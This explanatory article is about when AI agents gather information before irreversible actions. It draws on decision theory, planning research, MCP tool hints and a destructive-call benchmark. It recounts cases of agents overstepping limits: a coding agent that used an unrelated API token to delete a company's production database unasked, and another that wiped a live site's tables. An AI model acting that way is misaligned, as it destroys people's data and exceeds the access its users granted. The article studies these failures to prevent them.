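# Gathering information before irreversible steps in an agent's plan

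## What counts as a check, a commitment and an irreversible step

Gathering information before an irreversible step means finding out the facts the step depends on while it can still be called off. An oil company runs a seismic survey before it drills, and a surgeon orders a scan before an operation. Since the 1960s, decision theorists have studied when it is worth gathering such information. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions, have studied where in a plan to gather it. Both questions now matter for everyday software, because companies let AI agents act on live computer systems, where one command can destroy years of records.

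An AI agent here is a program in which a language model chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the model receives the result and chooses the next action. A plan is what the agent has decided in advance about those actions. It can be a fixed list of steps, or it can branch, so that step four depends on what the agent learned at step three.

### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. The next day the company's founder, Jer Crane, described the events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a code editor with an agent built in, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where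 developers try out changes before they reach production, the copy that customers use. It encountered a mismatch of access credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a block of disk storage that PocketOS rented from the cloud provider Railway.

To do that, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that lets a program send commands to Railway's servers. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains and did not know that it also allowed a program to delete volumes. The agent sent a single delete call, and the whole process took nine seconds. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and the volume held the production data.

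The agent had a volume's identifier and a token that Railway's servers would accept, and it assumed that deleting what it took for a staging volume would affect only staging. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed this, and that it had neither checked whether the two environments shared the volume nor read Railway's documentation. That statement is weak evidence about what went on inside the model. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and from the current conversation, and a model facing an angry user may well produce an apology whatever the real cause. But the case does not depend on that statement, because in Crane's account the agent went from the token to the delete call without looking at the volume.

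One or two read-only requests would very probably have shown the agent that production depended on the volume. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, a guide for developers, includes one such request that lists every volume in a project and another that returns the details of a volume in a particular environment. The token the agent had found worked for the whole of Railway's API, so the agent could have used it for both. The guide describes the delete call as permanent, and Railway's *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

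At first Crane could restore only a three-month-old backup, and on the Saturday rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reported for ABC News that Railway later restored everything, about 30 minutes after its chief executive and Crane got in touch. In the company's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that Railway keeps offsite copies against disasters such as a data centre failure, whether or not a customer has set up backups. He also disclosed that the web dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, while the same deletion through the API took effect at once and offered no undo. Railway has since given the API the same delay.

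The deletion still counts as irreversible even though the data was recovered. For making decisions, the definition that matters covers any write whose effects nobody can undo, or can undo only with enough effort or loss to affect the choice. PocketOS and its customers spent a weekend reconstructing bookings from payment histories and emails, and neither the agent nor Crane had any reason to count on the eventual recovery. The same deletion made through the dashboard would have been much less serious. Reversibility is a matter of degree, and it depends on how an action is carried out as well as on what the action is.

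Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about who was at fault. Crane blames Cursor, whose safety rules failed, and Railway, whose API required no confirmation and whose tokens, he writes, all carry full permissions. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required. Either way, several safeguards were missing, including a check by the agent, which would have taken the least effort.

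Reports of similar losses followed later in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped the finished season of a Swedish television show in October. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. In November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, an agent that was supposed to renumber pages deleted the current syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. He recovered the files through Dropbox. These reports show that the failure happens with different users and different kinds of data, but not how often it happens, because cases where an agent checked first don't make the news.

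### Reads and writes

The simplest way to sort an agent's steps is by whether they change the state of the environment. A read, such as listing volumes, does not change it, while a write, such as renaming or deleting a volume, does.

A command's name is a poor guide to whether it is a check, a commitment or an irreversible step. In July 2026 a developer who was reworking some pages of a personal website connected an agent running Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report based on the developer's Reddit post, traces the resulting data loss to "migrate diff", a command in the database tool Prisma. The command compares two versions of a database's structure, so it sounds read-only. But one of its settings is the address of a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that Prisma empties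 and rebuilds to make the comparison. The agent entered the live database's address there, and Prisma emptied all 22 tables. Backups restored only part of the contents.

That call was a write because of its argument. If the argument had pointed to a scratch database instead, the live site would have been untouched. An agent can therefore destroy something it only meant to inspect, so a rule such as "let the agent run anything that only compares or lists" is less safe than it sounds.

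### Acting to learn and acting to change

Steps can also differ in purpose. In 1994 the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio published a study of people playing Tetris, the computer game of fitting falling pieces together. They distinguished pragmatic actions, which directly advance the task, from epistemic actions, which uncover information or reduce the mental work needed to use information already there. Tetris players turn a falling piece partly to position it and partly to recognise its shape sooner.

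*Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) extends the distinction to agents built on language models and illustrates it with a Rubik's Cube. Turning one layer changes the puzzle, while turning the whole cube brings a hidden face into view without moving any piece relative to the others. An agent that can see only one face may reason about it without error and still not know the colours on the others, because the visible face doesn't determine them. The PocketOS agent was in this position. The volume's identifier was a string of letters and digits, and the agent could not have worked out from it which environment relied on the volume.

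A check is an epistemic action, a step taken to learn something rather than to change the world. Most checks are reads, but some are writes. Liu and colleagues divide epistemic actions into three modes. An agent can *acquire* evidence it lacks, for instance by querying a database or asking the user a question. It can *transform* evidence it already has into a form that shows what matters, for instance by sorting a long list by date so that the odd entry stands out. Or it can *probe* the system by doing something to it and watching the response. In their example of probing, an agent in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory for testing agents, builds a circuit with an unknown material to find out whether it conducts electricity. Building the circuit changes the laboratory, so this check is a write. An agent could similarly probe a storage volume by disconnecting it for a minute to see what stops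 working, though that may be a bad idea.

Purpose also matters when someone later reviews what an agent did. The reviewer works from the execution trace, the ordered record of the agent's calls, their arguments and their results. A trace shows, for example, whether the agent read a volume before deleting it, but not why it made each call, since a query sent to settle a doubt looks the same as one sent out of routine. Liu and colleagues therefore want traces to include the decision that was pending, the evidence before and after each epistemic action, and the change in evidence that the agent expected. Their position paper reports no experiments and leaves open whether an agent's own statement of its expectations would be reliable, which the PocketOS confession gives some reason to question.

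### Decisions and commitments

Ronald Howard, the Stanford engineer who named the field of decision analysis in the 1960s, defined a decision as an irrevocable allocation of resources, meaning one that is impossible or extremely costly to reverse. This is stricter than everyday usage. Someone who resolves to sell a house has not made a decision in Howard's sense until they sign the contract.

For an agent, the definition separates a plan from a commitment, which is the act of taking a step that closes off other options. An agent that writes "delete the old volume" in its plan hasn't deleted anything yet, and it can reconsider and remove the line without losing anything. It commits when it sends the call, and until then a check can still prevent a mistake.

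On a strict reading of Howard's wording, choosing to check is itself a small decision, because checks also use up resources that can't be recovered. These include the seconds a query takes, the fee for running the model, and the attention of a colleague who has to answer a question.

### The storage volume

A simplified version of the PocketOS case illustrates these terms. An agent is asked to free disk space in a company's cloud project, which has almost no space left. The project has a large volume with a name like "data-old". It looks like a leftover, but a live service may still be using it.

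The agent can take two steps, inspecting the volume and deleting it. Railway has a query for the inspection, and running it takes very little effort. A user's post on the company's support forum, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, shows that the query returns the identifier of the service attached to each volume, or an empty value if there is none. Suppose too that deletion is immediate and final, as it was through Railway's API in April. Four plans are then possible.

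| Plan | If a live service uses the volume | If nothing uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect, then delete only if nothing uses it | Service keeps its data; agent looks for space elsewhere | Space freed |
| Delete, then inspect | Service loses its data; agent learns of the loss | Space freed |
| Inspect, then delete whatever the result | Service loses its data, and the agent had the warning | Space freed |
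| Inspect, but never delete | Service keeps its data; disk still full | Disk still full, for no reason |

A check protects something only if it comes before the commitment and some possible result of it would change what the agent does next. Suppose an agent inspects a resource and deletes it only if nothing uses it. An agent that deletes first and then inspects may make the same two calls, but it gets the result too late to prevent the deletion. An agent that inspects first and deletes regardless of the result leaves a trace that looks careful, but it does as much damage as one that never inspected.

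Reads after a write are useful for verifying the result. A user wrote the forum post after deleting some detached volumes, receiving a report of success each time, and then listing the volumes again and finding them all still there. In the July accident, the agent stopped to look for damage and told the developer what it had done, which at least let the repairs begin. But a read made after a loss can only show the extent of the damage, even if the same read would have prevented the loss had it come earlier.

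Before deleting a volume, an agent needs to know whether anyone still needs the data on it. Checking whether a service uses the volume isn't enough, because a detached volume can still hold data someone needs. When a customer restores a backup on Railway, for example, the system creates a new volume and leaves the previous one in the project, detached from any service. Backups more recent than the restored one stay on the detached volume. An agent that deleted this volume after checking only that no service used it would delete the newest backups in the project.

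Even in a case like that, the agent should limit its checks. It could read the documentation for each command, compare the volume's contents with every other volume, write to the owner, and wait until the end of the month in case an accounting job still needs the data. Each step would reduce the doubt a little without removing it. Meanwhile the disk fills up, and customers are also harmed when a live database has no room to write. Checking can cause problems besides delay. An owner who gets fifteen questions a day will start approving them unread. Additional observations can also increase the exposure of private or sensitive data, as Liu and colleagues point out, and an agent that opens a volume's files to judge their importance may be reading customer records it should not see.

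A check is pointless, however quick, if its result cannot change the decision. For example, if the agent created the volume a minute ago, put nothing on it and gave no one else access, it has no reason to query who uses it. A check is worth making when the value of information, meaning the expected gain from deciding after the check instead of before it, outweighs the delay and effort of checking. For "data-old", the attachment query takes about a second and may save a company's records, so skipping it is hard to defend. Whether to wait until the end of the month is less clear and depends on how long the disk will last.

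## Finding out which steps cannot be undone

Checking before every step would take too long, so it helps to know beforehand which steps cannot be undone. An agent that renames the wrong volume can change the name back, but it may have no way to restore a volume it deleted. Researchers in automated planning have developed a test for this difference that a program can run. The test is a good starting point, but it leaves out some factors that affect whether a step can be undone in practice.

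### Undoing as a planning problem

In planning research, a state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment, such as "the volume exists" and "the booking service uses the volume". An action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before an agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues, 2016) defines an action as undoable in a state if some sequence of further actions leads from its result back to exactly that state. Undoing one action can take several others. In one standard test problem, a flight burns fuel, so undoing it takes refuelling, a flight back and another refuelling.

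A dead end is a state from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal. If the goal is reachable from a state *s*, an action taken in *s* can lead to a dead end only if it can't be undone, because otherwise the agent could return to *s* and reach the goal from there. Not every irreversible action leads to a dead end, though. For example, deleting an empty, unused volume can't be undone, but it doesn't prevent the agent from reaching the goal.

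Whether a state is a dead end depends on how the goal is written. If the goal is only "free disk space", deleting a production volume doesn't lead to a dead end, because it achieves the goal. A planner would rule out the deletion only if the goal also included keeping the bookings. Undoability doesn't depend on the goal, so it is the safer guide for an agent whose instructions omit most of what matters.

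Weber, Wada and colleagues (2013), in *Supporting Undoability in System Operations*, wrote a planning model of Amazon's cloud service that includes deleting a volume. In the model, an available volume can be deleted, after which it is no longer available. No ordinary operation reverses that. Other operations are harder to classify. Starting a stopped virtual machine gets it running again, but it may come back with a different network address. Weber and colleagues therefore let an administrator list the properties that an undo must restore and ignore the rest, such as creation times.

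Daum and colleagues relax the definition in another way. They call an action rectifiable if the agent can return to a state where everything that was true before is true again, even if some new facts are also true. Amazon's operation for creating an autoscaling group, a set of servers that grows and shrinks with demand, is rectifiable but not undoable. This weaker property is enough only if the new facts are harmless, which is doubtful if, for example, a stranger has learned a password.

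Daum and colleagues used a planner that can work under uncertainty to test whether an action can be undone. This avoids trying the action in every possible state, which quickly becomes impractical because the number of states doubles with every fact in the model. The planner starts from the result of the action, isn't given the state that came before, and must find a plan that restores that state whichever one it was. The plan may include observations and branch on their results. For example, if a satellite switches off an instrument, switching it on again erases the instrument's calibration. The satellite must then turn to a calibration target and back, and the right turns depend on where it was pointing. The planner classified 35 operations from the Amazon model, all correctly, in about 15 seconds total. It did less well on the field's standard test problems, and in several it classified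 few actions that a simpler test hadn't already classified.

In *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020) proved that deciding whether an action can be undone is at least as hard as planning itself when the undo sequence can be any length. They also defined uniform reversibility, where one fixed sequence undoes the action whatever the state was. Such an undo requires no observations, but few actions have one. In a later paper, *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (2026), Morak and colleagues show that a fixed undo sequence works in every state only if the action and its undo touch only the facts named in the action's precondition. Overwriting a file fails this condition because the precondition doesn't specify the old contents, so no fixed sequence of commands can restore them unless something saved them first.

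### Cost, time and other people

A step that can be undone may still cost too much to undo. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) give every action a cost and ask whether an agent can undo a step within a budget. In their shopping example, every action costs 1 except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. Taking an item out of the cart therefore costs 1. Once the agent has placed an order, restoring the full cart costs 3, because the agent must cancel the order, search for the item and add it again. If the item has already shipped, the agent must return it instead of cancelling, which raises the cost to 12.

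Those figures assume that all goes well. The product may become unavailable while the agent is adding it to the cart, forcing another search, and this can happen any number of times. The worst-case cost therefore has no upper bound, even though the agent will eventually succeed under the usual assumption that every possible outcome occurs sooner or later. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent ask a person before any step whose worst-case cost has no acceptable bound.

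The example also contains a deadline, because the step is easy to undo only until the parcel ships. Railway's 48-hour delay on volume deletions sets a similar deadline. The delay protects data only if someone notices the mistake in time, so an agent that relies on one should also plan a read before the deadline that would reveal the loss.

Sometimes an undo restores the agent's own system but not the world outside it. For example, people who have read a public message may still remember it after the agent deletes it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent or its user can write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The PocketOS data met the first condition, because Railway had offsite copies, but not the second, because only Railway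 could restore the data from those copies.

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and have published a registry that assigns one to each of 536 tools.

| Class | What it takes to recover | Example from the registry |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Running a read-only database query |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved state that no outsider has seen change | Committing code in Git, a version-control program |
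| R2, compensable | A further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | A person's help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Running a query that changes database records |

Their experiments also reveal a weakness in the planning definition, which counts an undo as successful even if it erases someone else's later work. In one test, an agent edited a file, a colleague later edited another paragraph, and a program then restored the saved copy. This returned the file to its exact earlier state but erased the colleague's edit. Likewise, removing a database table that the agent had created returned the database to its earlier state but also deleted a row that someone had since added. Merging the two sets of changes saved the colleague's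 paragraph, but when both edits fell on the same line, the merging program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

Assigning the classes takes judgement. Sufi reviewed a sample of the registry with AI assistance and gave 148 ratings, of which 75 matched the registry's own and 67 were higher. The disagreements were partly about whether outsiders might see a change and who could carry out the recovery. Sufi was the only reader and is also an author, so the review is weak evidence of how far independent readers would agree.

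### Learned estimates and tool annotations

Before most agents were built on language models, researchers tried to have agents learn from experience which steps could be undone. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2021) did this for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. According to *When to Ask for Help* (2022), the method uses a classifier that takes two states and estimates whether moving from the first to the second is more likely than moving back. If an agent's records often contain a whole vase followed by shards and never the reverse, breaking the vase is probably irreversible.

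The training examples came from states close together in time. *Learning to Undo* (2025) argues that this hides slower returns to an earlier state, and that the method relies on one threshold for all situations, which users must retune for each environment. A more basic obstacle to using the method on live systems is that the agent has to do some irreversible damage to learn, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a company's database.

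For tools that language models call, developers can supply labels instead. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way of connecting AI applications to outside tools. A server offers the tools, and the host, meaning the application the user works in, forwards the model's calls to them. Since March 2025 the protocol has let a server annotate each tool. A Model Context Protocol post from March 2026 lists four yes-or-no hints:

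- `readOnlyHint`: the tool changes nothing (default: false).
- `destructiveHint`: the tool may delete or overwrite things, rather than only add them (default: true).
- `idempotentHint`: repeating the same call has no further effect (default: false).
- `openWorldHint`: the tool deals with outside systems such as the internet (default: true).

The defaults are pessimistic, so a host should treat an unlabelled tool as one that may destroy data. Unlabelled tools are common. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no annotations on 1,626 of 2,766 tools, and each server had labelled either all of its tools or none. Existing labels are often uninformative. In a census of 98,291 tools, *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) found that 52.8% combined a read-only label with a value for `destructiveHint`, which has no meaning for a read-only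 tool. Excluding the largest publisher, the share was 26%.

A server's owner writes the labels, so the protocol requires hosts to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) points out that even an accurate label protects the user only if it makes the host prompt the user for approval.

The hints also leave out much of what determines whether a mistake is recoverable, such as how long an undo stays available or who can perform it. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints of 481 tools into their five classes, 118 tools got a different class from the one in the registry. No combination of hints produced R2, the class for steps an agent can compensate for at a known cost.

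### Labelling functions by running them

Labels are more dependable if someone has run the tool and recorded what it changed. *CAREFUL-BENCH* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) did this for the 128 functions in the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of how well language models call functions. The multi-turn part simulates eight services, including a file system, a messaging service, a trading account and a travel agency. The official checker tests whether the model's calls leave the services in the same state as the answer key's calls, and whether the model's results include all the results from the key's calls. It ignores extra calls that don't affect either check.

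Kovalenko and Redchych recorded a simulator's state before and after each function call. They used calls from the answer key, logged calls by six models, and test calls made from up to 40 starting states per service. They classed a function as a write if any successful call changed the state, and as a read otherwise. To find out whether a write was idempotent, they repeated the call and checked for further changes. They also noted which parts of the state each write changed.

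The result was 79 reads and 49 writes, and 16 of the writes were not idempotent. (The breakdown by service has 78 reads because it separately lists a command that changes only the current folder.) Some functions are easy to misclassify from their names alone. Cancelling an order, for example, is idempotent because the second attempt fails harmlessly.

Comparing states can't settle which writes are destructive, so the two authors and two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, each labeled the writes without seeing the others' labels. A write counted as destructive if it reached a third party or couldn't be undone, which included deleting or overwriting data, moving money and acting in the physical world. All four annotators agreed on 38 of the 49 writes. The humans disagreed with the models on three. Only the models counted overwriting a file and filing a support ticket as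 destructive, and only the humans counted removing an empty folder. Redchych alone marked six more functions as destructive, including unfollowing someone and pressing a car's brake pedal.

The final list has 24 destructive functions because the authors included every function that at least one annotator marked. This cautious rule makes "destructive" much broader than "irreversible". For example, the list includes pressing a brake pedal and unfollowing a user, both of which can be undone. It also includes moving a file, although the authors had earlier cited labelling that function as destructive as an example of the errors people make when labelling by hand.

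With the labels in place, Kovalenko and Redchych examined the answer key. In the basic category, 322 of the 734 turns include a destructive call, and none of those calls follows a confirmation. The user has asked for these actions, so including them in the key isn't a mistake. But a model that responds with "Shall I delete it?" instead of making the call gets no reply from the scripted user and fails the turn.

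They then replayed logged runs and failed any conversation that contained a duplicated write or a destructive call not in the answer key. The leading model, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, fell from 77.0% to 62.5% in the basic category. Claude Sonnet 5.5 overtook it, falling only from 71.5% to 69.0%. The order of the 11 open models hardly changed. Models made unrequested destructive calls most often when the function they needed was missing and they used a destructive one instead. The PocketOS agent improvised in a similar way, making its deletion when its credentials didn't match.

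These counts depend heavily on the labels. Claude Haiku 5.5 made 70 unrequested destructive calls by Kovalenko's labels and 201 by the final list, though the ranking of models stayed almost the same. The scores also don't measure whether a model checked before it wrote. A penalty for writing without an earlier read was considered but dropped, because users state every value the model needs and the answer key often includes writes with no earlier read.

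Giving models the labels made no measurable difference. Kovalenko and Redchych added them to the function descriptions in MCP's vocabulary and reran eight models. No model's accuracy changed significantly, and unrequested destructive calls fell for three models and rose for five. The eight were Claude Haiku 5.5 and seven open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and nobody told them to use the labels. A stronger model or an explicit instruction might give a different result.

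Another experiment added a scripted user who answers questions. Haiku's average score rose by 4.4 points, but mostly because it could now get clarification. No model completed more than six of the 712 conversations that required a destructive call with every such call confirmed.

### The same call on different objects

A label on a function covers every object the function can act on. Deleting an empty volume is harmless, but it gets the same label as deleting one that holds a company's only customer records. In their 2026 paper, Morak and colleagues treat a general action such as "delete a volume" as reversible only if every specific instance of it is reversible. They prove that no program can decide this for every action and every possible condition on the starting state. A program can decide it if the set of objects is fixed and known, though the computation may be enormous.

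Whether a step can be undone depends on the circumstances as well as the object it affects. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a web form, closed the tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored the unsaved text in an ordinary text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored it in a rich-text editor.

Labels can account for some of this if they depend on a call's arguments, such as the database address that caused the Prisma accident. Waghmare and Sufi give each tool the class of its broadest effect and lower it only when the arguments match a narrowly defined safe form. The absence of obviously dangerous words isn't enough to lower the class, because a database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads but can call a function that writes.

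An agent may need to inspect an object just to find out whether a step that changes it can be undone. Weber and colleagues distinguish two ways to test whether an operation is reversible. Testing it in advance for all situations can reject it because of a situation that never arises. Testing it in the current state just before use is exact, but it takes time because the program must first read that state.

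An agent can also make an irreversible step reversible before taking it. It could copy the contents of "data-old" and confirm that the copy is complete before deleting the volume. The copy would have to be stored elsewhere, because wiping a volume on Railway also deletes its backups. Weber and colleagues instead replaced each deletion with a "pseudo-delete" that an administrator can reverse, and carried out the real deletion only on a separate command. The volume still takes up disk space until someone gives that command, which is a drawback if the agent has to free space.

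## Working out whether a check is worth its cost

An agent that knows a deletion is final still has to decide whether to inspect the volume first. Decision theory has a formula for the value of information, so the agent can compare the expected gain from a check with the time and resources it takes.

### The value of information

A utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an action is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. Suppose deleting the volume "data-old" has a utility of 10 if nothing uses it and -1,000 if a live service does, while leaving it alone has a utility of 0. The agent estimates the probability that a live service uses it at 0.005.

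Deleting the volume immediately has an expected utility of 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 4.95. Leaving it alone has a utility of 0, so an agent that had to choose without checking should delete. Now suppose the agent can first run a perfect check, one that always reveals whether a service uses the volume. With probability 0.995, the agent finds the volume unused, deletes it and gains 10. Otherwise it leaves the volume alone and gets 0. The expected utility is 9.95, so the check adds 5.0.

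The general formula for the value of information (VoI) is:

VoI = Σ P(*y*) × max E[U(*a*) | *y*] − max E[U(*a*)]

Here *y* is a possible result of the check, *a* is an action, and E[U(*a*) | *y*] is the expected utility of *a* after the agent sees *y*. The sum runs over all results, and each "max" picks the best action. Ronald Howard described this way of valuing information in a 1966 article, *Information Value Theory*.

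The agent still has to subtract the cost of the check, which the formula leaves out. If the attachment query costs 0.01 on this scale, the agent should run it. If the agent can find out only by interrupting a colleague, at a cost of 6, it should delete without asking. Anyone who finds that reckless probably thinks the loss is larger than 1,000 or more likely than one in 200.

A perfect check would also be worth 5.0 if the chance that a service uses the volume were 0.5. The agent would otherwise leave the volume alone, and the check would allow it to delete the volume half the time. At 0.005, the agent would otherwise delete the volume, and the check is valuable because it prevents the deletion if a service uses the volume. The check is worth most, about 9.9, when the chance is one in 101, because deleting the volume and leaving it alone are then equally good. "Check when you feel unsure"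 is therefore a poor rule for an agent, because the check is worth as much when the agent is 99.5% sure that the volume is unused as when it considers both possibilities equally likely.

Real checks sometimes give wrong results. Suppose the agent searches the company's configuration files for the volume's name. The search flags 90% of the volumes that a service uses, but also 10% of unused ones, because old files still mention them. The table splits each action's expected utility between cases where the search flags the volume and cases where it doesn't.

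| | Search flags the volume | Search finds nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | −3.505 | 8.455 | 4.95 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better action in each column | 0 | 8.455 | 8.455 |

A flag raises the chance the volume is in use to only about 4.3%, since unused volumes are so much more common. That is still above one in 101, so the agent should leave a flagged volume alone. The search is worth 8.455 − 4.95, or about 3.5.

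The agent could also copy the volume before deleting it. If the copy cuts the loss from 1,000 to 50, deleting has an expected utility of 9.70, so the copy is worth 4.75. The agent can compare this value with the value of a check, although a copy isn't itself a check because the agent learns nothing from it.

The copy also changes what the checks are worth. Deleting is now the better choice unless the chance of a live service exceeds one in six. A flag doesn't raise the chance to anywhere near that level, so the agent would delete regardless of what the search found, which makes the search worth nothing. Even a perfect check is now worth only 0.25. The agent therefore can't value each precaution separately and add up the results, and it has to redo the calculation after each precaution it takes.

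### Why a free check cannot lower expected utility

In the table, an agent that chooses now has to pick one row and take its total. An agent that searches first can pick the larger entry in each column. Each of these entries is at least as large as any row's entry in the same column, so together they add up to at least as much as any row's total. The same argument works for any number of actions and results, so a free check never lowers expected utility, and it raises it unless one action is best whatever the result.

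The statistician I. J. Good published this proof in 1967 to answer a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. A horse has one probability of winning given that a champion jockey will ride it, and another given the jockey and many other facts. Each probability is correct relative to its evidence, so why should a gambler prefer to bet using the one based on more facts? Good answered that the gambler can expect to do better that way. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to earlier work, namely an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by the statistician Leonard Savage.

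The theorem applies to the average outcome, calculated with the agent's own probabilities, so a check can still make things worse in a particular case. For example, one in ten searches of an unused volume raises a false alarm, and the agent then gives up a gain of 10.

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell extended the comparison to pairs of checks. Suppose someone could imitate check B by running check A and adding random errors to its result. For instance, they could imitate the file search by running a perfect check and misreporting one result in ten. Blackwell proved that every agent that maximises expected utility then values A at least as highly as B, whatever decision it faces. He also proved the converse.

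In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye explains that the more informative check is better because it lets the agent carry out plans that the less informative one doesn't. A perfect check lets the agent delete the volume exactly when nothing uses it, which no rule for responding to the file search's result can achieve.

The proof makes several assumptions, which Skyrms states in *The Value of Knowledge*. One is that checking does not change the situation or remove an option. Skyrms's counterexample comes from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up.

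The proof also assumes the agent is certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly and then choose the best action. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that an agent can have good reason to doubt this, and that rationality may then require it to refuse free, relevant information. For "data-old", the doubt must be fairly serious to matter. The agent might respond to a perfect check backwards, deleting the volume if a service uses it and keeping it otherwise. Checking first is still better than deleting at once as long as the chance of this is below about one in three.

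### When an agent might refuse free information

Information can hurt an agent when other people know the agent has it. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes a game by the economist Martin Osborne in which the world is in one of two equally likely states. Player 1 can cooperate or play safe. If Player 1 cooperates, Player 2 can choose a steady move that gives each player a payoff of 2. Player 2 also has two risky moves, each of which gives Player 2 a payoff of 3 in one state and 0 in the other, and gives Player 1 nothing.

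When neither player knows the state, a risky move yields only 1.5 on average, so Player 2 chooses the steady move. Player 1 can predict this and cooperates. If Player 2 learns the state and Player 1 knows that, Player 1 expects Player 2 to choose the risky move that yields 3, and so plays safe. Player 2 then gets at most 1.5 instead of 2, and would have been better off not knowing.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that public news can leave a whole group worse off. For example, farmers may agree in spring to share the losses from a bad harvest, but once a perfect forecast reveals whose harvest will fail, the others have no reason to sign. A supplier in a negotiation might also react to what an agent knows, unlike a storage volume.

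Some exceptions arise with a single decision maker who doesn't maximise expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a theory for people who give extra weight to bad outcomes. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) explains the calculation. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, then adds each possible improvement multiplied by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. Setting *r*(*p*) = *p* gives ordinary expected utility, while *r*(*p*) = *p*² makes improvements count for less, so the worst outcome weighs more heavily.

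Ye gives an example with this second function. The agent has to choose between two bets on which of three states is true.

| | State A (probability 1/6) | State B (1/3) | State C (1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Riskier bet | −1 | 4 | 0 |

The safer bet has a risk-weighted value of (1/2)² + (1/6)² = 0.28. The riskier one has −1 + (5/6)² + 4 × (1/3)² = 0.14, so the agent prefers the safer bet. Suppose it can find out for free whether state C is true before choosing. If C is true, both bets pay 0, so the choice doesn't matter. If C is false, the safer bet is worth 1.11 and the riskier one 1.22, so the agent would switch to the riskier bet. Checking first therefore has the same payoffs as choosing the riskier bet now. The agent values that bet half as much as the safer one, so it should decline to check.

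Buchak argues in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) that evidence can mislead an agent even when it is true, by leading it to take an action that turns out worse than the one it would otherwise have taken. The likely benefits of evidence always make up for this risk for an expected-utility maximiser, but they may not for a sufficiently cautious agent.

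The refusal depends on the agent expecting to change its mind. If it could bind itself to take the safer bet whatever it learned, looking would do no harm. Ye uses this point to replace Good's principle with the claim that more evidence is never worse for an agent that is certain to follow the plan that looked best at the outset. This condition is realistic for software because a developer can program the response to each result before the check runs.

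Agents that can't give exact probabilities may also refuse free information. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld explored such cases in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), and Wheeler works through one that goes back to Seidenfeld. Someone puts Germany's chance of winning the next World Cup somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9. A fair coin is tossed, and a bet pays €1 if the two events match (Germany wins and the coin shows heads, or Germany loses and it shows tails) and costs €1 if they don't. Before the person sees the coin, the chance of a match is exactly one half, however good Germany is. The bet is therefore worth €0, and the person would rather keep it than pay 50 cents to get out.

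Once the person sees heads, a match means that Germany wins, so the chance of a match is again anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. The same happens with tails. Someone who judges options by their worst case now values the bet at −€0.80 and pays the 50 cents. Knowing this in advance, they would rather not see the coin.

It is hard to accept that looking at a coin would make someone pay to escape a bet they were happy to hold, and the worst-case rule may be to blame. Steele and Bradley (2016) prefer decision theories that permit an agent to avoid free evidence over those that require the agent to avoid it. An agent told to "assume the worst" whenever it lacks a firm probability would follow a similar rule and could also turn down useful checks.

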